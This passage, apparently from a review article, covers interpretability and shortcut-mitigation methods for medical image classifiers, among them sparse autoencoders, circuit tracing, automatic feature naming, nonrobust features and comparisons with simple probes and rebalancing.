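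They trained an SAE on the foundation model and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups. For each feature, they showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated that feature most, with the active area highlighted. The model then scored from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue. They tried two prompts. The first explained that every collapsed lung in the training data came with a drain. The second did not mention drains and asked for anything that was not itself evidence of a collapsed lung, although its examples included medical devices. The model selected 24 features with the first prompt and 38 with the second, and 18 features appeared in both sets. Without being told about the drain, it still gave a drain feature 9 out of 10, and it also flagged ECG leads, text and image borders.

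This is encouraging for automated audits, but chest drains are a well-known shortcut, and a language model's training data may describe them. A metal token specific to one hospital would be a harder test.

Fel and colleagues then used the selected features to score another 600 X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones and took the differences between their embeddings. From these differences they derived up to eight directions, v₁ to v₈, and penalised the classifier's use of them. The simplest version extends the Reveal2Revise penalty to all of these directions:

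loss = error in the diagnosis + λ × [(w · v₁)² + … + (w · v₈)²]

where w is the classifier's list of weights. The embedding itself stays unchanged.

The test set had 25 patients in each of four groups, defined by whether they had a collapsed lung and whether they had a drain. The main measure was accuracy in the worst group. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on data balanced across the groups reached 56.0%. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result, with either prompt. Using eight directions worked better than using one. A single direction may miss part of the shortcut, because drains vary in side and position and the selected features also covered other cues. Erasing a single direction found with drain labels, using methods such as LEACE, also closed most of the gap between ordinary and balanced training.

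Removing the shortcut component repairs the classifier, but only modestly. An accuracy of 56% is only slightly better than guessing between two answers. The groups are also small. With 14 correct answers out of 25, the 95% confidence interval is about 37% to 73%, so it is hard to tell whether the repaired classifier matches balanced training or exceeds it.

The procedure still needed drain labels, even though the language model did not. Fel and colleagues used them to balance the 600 X-rays so that half the patients with each diagnosis had a drain. Without this balance, few pairs of patients with the same diagnosis would differ in whether they had a drain. They also chose the penalty's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires the same labels. The method needs to outperform training the classifier's final layer on the 600 balanced X-rays, since a hospital that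 had them could do that instead.

### Repair without a named component

Müller and Berens compared methods that need a label for the cue but do not require finding the shortcut component. In their main chest X-ray experiment, the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. They selected the training images so that 95% of the men and 5% of the women had fluid. They reversed these proportions in one test set.

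The simplest method, rebalancing, shows the rare combinations more often during training. An adversarial method trains a second classifier to predict sex from the embedding, while the network learns to make that prediction fail. Other methods split the embedding into two parts, z₁ for the diagnosis and z₂ for sex, and minimise

loss = average error on the two tasks + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂

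Distance correlation is one measure of dependence. It is high if pairs of images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂, and zero only if the two parts are independent. Mutual information is another measure, which a separate network estimates during training.

Müller and Berens also tested the methods on retinal scans, where the diagnosis was drusen (small deposits under the retina) and the cue was a filter that imitated scanner noise. The table gives the AUROC for each diagnosis.

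| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, link reversed | Retina, original test | Retina, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

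On the X-rays, rebalancing alone performed almost as well as the best methods, and it took two minutes of training, compared with 52 for mutual information. Any component-based repair should be compared with rebalancing when the training data contain some exceptions to the shortcut. Rebalancing works by showing those exceptions more often, so it could not be used on Fel and colleagues' data, which had none.

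The repaired networks differed much more in what they encoded than in their AUROC. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the embedding meant for the diagnosis with 85% accuracy before any repair, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing combined with distance correlation. On the retinal scans, the filter was still detectable with 80% accuracy after rebalancing, and the combined method did have a higher AUROC than rebalancing alone. The remaining information may have hurt performance there, although the results for rebalancing varied a lot between runs.

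The benefit also depends on how strong the shortcut is. On the retinal scans, clear gains appeared only when at least 90% of the training images with the filter showed drusen. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. A repair that succeeds on an extreme planted shortcut may therefore make little difference to a weaker one in ordinary hospital data.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) proposes recalibrating the scores within each group, as if the disease were equally common in all of them, without changing the representation. In the X-ray training data above, the odds of fluid were 19 to 1 for men and 1 to 19 for women. If a classifier had learned exactly these odds, dividing men's predicted odds by 19 and multiplying women's by 19 would cancel the effect of sex. A hospital would have to know each new patient's group, which is easy for sex but harder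 for a cue that nobody records.

Müller and Berens warn that a network can switch to another shortcut when the first is controlled, as DeGrave and colleagues had noted for COVID-19 classifiers. For example, balancing chest X-rays by sex would not stop a classifier from using a pacemaker or the text marker from a portable X-ray machine as a sign of fluid around the lungs.

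## Which methods from language and natural-image models are unlikely to transfer?

Removing a shortcut component helps only if researchers have identified the right one. Most tools for doing so come from work on text or everyday photographs, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for clinical images.

| Method | What it assumes | Do clinical images meet it? | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
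| Circuit tracing | Researchers can make a matching image without the sign | Sometimes for small lesions, rarely for diffuse disease | Argument |
| Automatic naming | The describer can see what a feature's images share | Yes for organs and imaging planes, often not for subtle lesions | Some evidence |
| Sparse features | Signs are present or absent, and common enough to learn | Often not | Mostly argument |
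| Pretraining on photographs | Photographs teach the distinctions that matter | It depends on the sign | A few experiments |
| SAE features as detectors | A few features capture a known concept | Usually less well than a probe does | Experiments, mostly on text |

### Circuit tracing

A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied single attention heads, but circuit tracing also maps the connections between components, called edges. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that every later component takes as input, so every component has an edge to every later one.

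Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, introduced Vi-CD, which finds circuits in vision transformers. To find the circuit for "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Take 128 zebra photographs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make a copy of each photograph with the zebra cut out and the gap filled with plausible background.
3. Run both versions through the network and record what each component adds to the total.
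4. Choose an edge and replace what the sender passes to that receiver with its output for the zebra-free copy.
5. Measure how far the zebra score falls relative to other classes. If the fall is below a threshold, prune the edge, leave the replacement in place and move on to the next edge.
6. Test how accurately the network recognises zebras with only the remaining edges intact.

To save time, Vi-CD treats all the heads in a layer as one receiver, which leaves about 2,000 edges in ViT-Base. Its circuits kept nearly all of the network's accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, while the best competing method needed about ten times as many.

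This procedure can hide a shortcut. Suppose three heads contribute to the score for a collapsed lung, and the edited X-ray shows a normal lung but keeps the text in the corner:

| Head responds to | Original X-ray | Edited X-ray | Fall in score if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the collapsed lung | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Text in the corner | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ribs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, only the first edge survives. The circuit's score is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.4, close to the original 3.5, so the circuit looks like a complete explanation even though 1.0 of that score still comes from the text. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to keep background cues out of the circuit. That makes sense for studying how a network recognises zebras, but not for auditing a medical classifier.

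An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on text in the image can trace its circuits using two images that differ only in that text. Żukowska and colleagues did this with OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to captions and can be fooled by a misleading word in the picture. They traced the circuit that carried the word's influence and suppressed the word's signal along it. The share of images in which large text fooled the model fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. This use of circuit tracing seems the most likely to transfer to X-rays. But once a hospital has X-rays with and without the text, it can check whether the text matters by comparing the classifier's diagnoses, and the circuit would add information about where in the model to intervene.

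Pairs that differ in a sign of disease are harder to make. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that suitable pairs are feasible for tasks built from templates but much harder to construct for natural tasks. An editor can remove a small lung nodule from an image, but an enlarged heart changes the shape of the structures around it, and some diseases affect the whole lung. The image generators described earlier could draw a healthy version, though they may add new cues.

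Nobody appears to have published an edge-level circuit for a medical image classifier, so this verdict rests on reasoning rather than direct tests. Tang and colleagues used transcoders only to predict the second-to-last layer of a chest X-ray classifier, and they did not trace connections between features. In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in models that answer questions about medical images, comparing runs with and without a misleading sentence, such as one that contradicted a visible pneumonia. Fewer than 1% of the heads strongly affected whether the model followed the sentence and were not needed for ordinary questions. Suppressing such heads reduced how often the models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. Patching can therefore work in medical models, but removing a disease from an image is much harder than removing a sentence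 from a prompt.

A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of each edge without testing it. *MIB* (2025) gives the formula as

estimated effect = (a − a′) × slope of the score with respect to the receiver's input

where a and a′ are the sender's outputs for the two images. The estimate can be badly wrong when the network's response is curved. Suppose the score is a probability of 0.98, produced by squashing an input of 4, and replacing the edge would reduce the input to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The true effect is 0.48, but the slope at 4 is only 0.018, so the estimate is 0.07. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and proposes a correction that takes the curvature into account. In Żukowska and colleagues' tests on ViT-Base, the uncorrected method did little better than pruning edges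 at random.

Another approach traces connections between transcoder features and needs no edited images. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, calculated the weight of the edge from feature s to feature t as

weight = activation of s × slope of t's activation with respect to s

They kept only positive edges. In a clinical classifier, this would leave out features that lower the score, such as one for normal lung markings, which are evidence against a collapsed lung. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead removes edges with negligible weights of either sign, and human experts then work out the final circuit.

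This approach works only if the transcoders imitate the network accurately. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that transcoders could replace late layers with little loss in performance, but performance fell when they replaced every layer for every patch. This may be a serious problem for small lesions, because a tiny calcification may occupy only one or two patches. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applies the approach to models of single cells, so biological data are not an obstacle in themselves.

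Circuits also vary between runs. When Żukowska and colleagues traced the same class using different photographs, two circuits shared 60% to 80% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. At 70%, two circuits of 200 edges would share about 165. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. An edge's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

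### Automatic naming

Automatic naming works only if the describer, usually a model that takes both images and text, can identify what the images that most strongly activate a feature have in common. Ding and colleagues used simple icons, such as an angry face with flames, and had a GPT model list the objects, colours and shapes in them. When people checked lists of ten concepts, an average of 0.68 were missing from the icon, compared with 8.36 for random lists.

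Organs and imaging planes are similarly easy to see. Wesp and colleagues obtained good names for features related to them, but MedGemma, the model that generated the names, also received metadata such as the scan type and orientation. It could therefore name a feature "axial MRI" without recognising either property in the image.

Lesions are harder for MedGemma to recognize, and in Kale and Bajwa's test it detected only 38% of collapsed lungs. Suppose a feature responds perfectly to collapsed lungs, and MedGemma is given five of the images that activate it most strongly. If MedGemma detects each collapsed lung independently with a probability of 38%, it has only a 28% chance of detecting at least three of the five. These images may be easier than average, and Wesp and colleagues may have used a different version of the model. But a model that misses the collapsed lungs may name the feature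 after something else in the images, such as a tube.

Scores for automatic naming can also be too high. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out that averaging over randomly chosen features can hide a few that are active very often but have no clear meaning. They suggest giving frequently active features more weight. Wesp and colleagues tested naming only on the 100 features with the clearest links to organs, so we can infer little from their results about the features that are active most often.

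### Patterns that people cannot see

Some patterns may be invisible to any describer. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, studied patterns that predict the diagnosis but that a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can reverse. They call these nonrobust features. They used five collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, CT slices and tissue, and isolated the nonrobust features in four steps:

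1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. For each image that it classifies correctly, choose a random new label. Change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels so that the network gives the new label.
3. Train a second network on the altered images with their new labels.
4. Test the second network on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a radiologist, the altered images look unchanged but mislabelled. The second network can't learn the diagnosis from the visible signs, because these no longer match the labels. Yet its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59% on tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The alterations may have slightly strengthened visible signs of the new label, which could account for some of this accuracy.

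Mouton and colleagues also trained networks to give the same answer before and after such changes, which forces the networks to rely mainly on robust features. The table compares these networks with ordinary ones on normal test images and on images with added noise, blur and similar faults.

| Network | Tissue, normal | Tissue, faults added | Retina, normal | Retina, faults added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
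| Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Mainly robust features | 76.1% | 45.8% | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Nonrobust features seem to improve accuracy on familiar images while making networks more fragile. The evidence comes from convolutional networks and images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and the faults were artificial. Nobody has shown how much a full-size clinical classifier depends on these features.

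If an SAE feature responded to a nonrobust feature, its strongest images might have nothing visible in common, and neither a language model nor a pathologist could name the SAE feature correctly. Mouton and colleagues did not train SAEs, so they did not test this. A nonrobust feature is not necessarily a shortcut, since it could reflect a real difference in tissue that people cannot see. One option is to train the classifier to avoid nonrobust features before interpreting it. In Mouton and colleagues' example of a CT slice, the robust network's heatmap stayed on the kidney when they altered the image slightly, while the ordinary network's heatmap looked almost like noise. In their experiments, robust training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points.

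### Continuous, spread-out and rare signs

SAEs describe an image with a few active features, which suits concepts that are either present or absent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs only on yes-or-no questions because researchers mostly think of the features as on or off. But many biomarkers are amounts, such as the cardiothoracic ratio or the percentage of tissue occupied by lymphocytes.

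The L1 penalty shrinks activations and can reduce weak ones to zero. With λ = 0.4, as in the earlier example, it lowers an activation by 0.2, so a sign with a strength of 0.1 disappears. A TopK SAE instead drops a faint sign whenever k other features are stronger. Signs of early disease are often faint, so these losses could matter most where detection is most useful.

SAE features can still track amounts. Le and colleagues found that plasma cell counts rose linearly with the average activation of their plasma cell feature, while counts of other cells stayed the same or fell. This is good evidence that the features are not simply on or off, although we can infer little about individual patches from an average trend.

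Researchers also need to combine patches in a way that matches the definition of the biomarker. Suppose lymphocytes fill 10% of every patch on one slide, while on another they fill a tenth of the patches completely and are absent from the rest. Both slides have 10% overall, but counting the patches where a lymphocyte feature is active would give the first slide a score of 100% and the second 10%. Averaging the activations would correctly measure the overall amount if they were proportional to it, but would not show whether the cells were clustered.

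Wesp and colleagues' SAEs worked on separate slices, so they could not use a scan's third dimension. A blood vessel cut crosswise can look like a small nodule in one slice, and radiologists tell the two apart by following the structure through neighbouring slices. A tumour's volume also depends on all the slices that contain it. Researchers could add up activations across slices, but this would not recover a sign that no single slice shows.

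Preparing the images can also remove physical information. CT scanners measure density on a fixed scale where water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Wesp and colleagues converted these values to 256 grey levels using one of 38 brightness windows, depending on the type of study. Water becomes grey level 164 in their thorax window (centre −200, width 1,400) and 115 in their abdomen window (centre 50, width 1,000). A feature that measured density consistently across studies would have to correct for the window.

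Rare signs are hard to learn because they barely affect the training loss. A feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 5 on 0.4% of X-rays lowers the average error by 0.02. A feature that reduces it by only 0.1 on half of them lowers the average by 0.05, so training favours the common feature.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed specialised SAEs for rare concepts in language models. They start with a few examples, search a large collection for similar texts, and continue training a general SAE on what they find. They also tested a tilted loss, which gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

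tilted loss = (1/t) × log(average of e^(t × loss))

If nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2, the ordinary average is 0.29. With t = 5, the tilted loss is 1.54, and improving the one bad example lowers it much more than it lowers the average. In a test on professional biographies, a specialised SAE trained with the ordinary loss made it easier to remove a gender shortcut from a classifier, raising accuracy in the worst group by 12.5%.

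A hospital could use the same method to search its archive for images that resemble a few cases of a rare disease. But images may have similar embeddings because they come from the same scanner, so the search could select for that shortcut as well as the disease. The tilted loss would also give more weight to any badly reconstructed image, including one with an unusual artifact. Muhamed and colleagues tested only text, so researchers would need to check for both problems on clinical images.

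### Is medical pretraining necessary?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether a network needs medical training to have interpretable features. Le and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on their pathology model and on a transformer of the same design that had learned from everyday photographs. The photograph model's features correlated only weakly with all five cell counts. But Wesp and colleagues found more interpretable features in DINOv3, a general model, than in BiomedParse, a biomedical one.

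The measures explain much of this. Wesp and colleagues scored each feature by the organs visible in the ten slices that activated it most:

score = average overlap of the organ lists × (1 − entropy ÷ log 121)

The entropy is higher when the slices show more organs in similar numbers, and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten slices show the same four organs, the overlap is 1 and the score is 0.71. A feature that responds only to calcified arteries, wherever they are in the body, has one clear meaning. But if its slices have an average overlap of 0.1 and show 20 organs equally often, its score is 0.04, which would class it as almost uninterpretable.

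A general model may therefore be good enough for organs, which are large and have distinct outlines, while telling plasma cells from lymphocytes may require training on tissue images. The gene benchmark by Vilars and colleagues supports judging each sign separately, because pathology training made a large difference for pancreatic islets but not for fat cells.

DINOv3 is much newer than the model Le and colleagues used for comparison, and it differs from BiomedParse in architecture and training method as well as training images. A direct test would measure both cell counts and organs with the same group of general and medical models. Until that test is done, a hospital should choose a model by testing it on the sign of interest.

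### Sparse features against simple probes

The strongest negative evidence on SAEs comes from language models. In the comparison on 113 text tasks mentioned earlier, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe for each task on the SAE features that differed most between its two answers. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once from five ordinary methods and once from the same five plus the SAE probe. They chose the SAE probe for 14 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average AUROC on test data.

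SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, when some labels were wrong or when the test data differed from the training data. Medical researchers face all four conditions, so these results are relevant to clinical images even though they come from outside medical imaging.

Smith and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways absent from training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded useful information. Witte and colleagues' SAE caused a similar loss on thin sections of prostate tissue.

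The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move towards methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks with current models.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tests concern known concepts, while SAEs are most useful for finding unknown ones. Smith and colleagues provide some support for this, since their SAE probes quickly revealed accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless requests, such as whether a request ended in brackets. But they thought they could have found these differences without SAEs given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues found spurious correlations equally well with simpler methods. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore addresses the results on detecting known ones, but it does not establish that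 SAEs are the best way to find unknown ones.

Better SAEs might change the comparison. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that a future version of SAEs could be useful even if current versions are not. Peng and colleagues also cite newer studies in which SAEs do better with known concepts.

Results also depend on how researchers use the features. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove gender from the embeddings of face photographs. They measured how far the balance of men and women in search results differed from the balance in the dataset, with 0 meaning no difference. Selecting gender features with a probe and setting them to zero worsened the score from 0.114 to 0.260. When they instead combined the encoder directions of selected features into one direction and removed it from the original embedding, the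 score improved to 0.079, and AUROC in the worst group hardly changed (0.752 instead of 0.755).

This method keeps the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which would be valuable in a diagnosis. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a clinical shortcut. The usual method of setting features to zero can also work, as it did for the tissue folds in PICASSO.

For known biomarkers, Vilars and colleagues' results on tissue agree with the evidence from text, so researchers who want to detect a known sign should start with a probe.

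### Checking against measurements

Language researchers have no independent list of the concepts a model should contain, and Smith and colleagues doubt that a single correct list exists. Medical researchers can often check features against annotations or other data about the images. *Beyond Explainability*, an article about AI in radiology, notes that if a feature seems to represent a collapsed lung, researchers can compare it with radiologists' annotations. Wesp and colleagues had 138 pieces of information about each slice, including which organs it showed, so they could score thousands of features without asking anyone to interpret images.

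Measurements also allow stricter tests of a feature's name than judging whether it sounds right. Outlines of the heart and chest give the cardiothoracic ratio, so researchers could plot a feature's activation against the ratio and see whether it rises steadily, jumps at a threshold or levels off. They could repeat the test within each hospital and each sex. On CT, the distance between pixels is known in millimetres, so they could test whether a "large nodule" feature tracks the nodule's real size or just the number of pixels it covers. Scanning the same tissue slide on two machines shows how much the scanner alone changes a feature's activation.

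These references contain errors. Radiologists disagree about breast density, and software that outlines organs can miss the edge of a diseased one. The references also exist only for things that someone has decided to measure. If a feature predicts a disease but matches no existing measurement, researchers have to make a new measurement, for example by staining the tissue for a particular protein or measuring gene activity where the feature is active.
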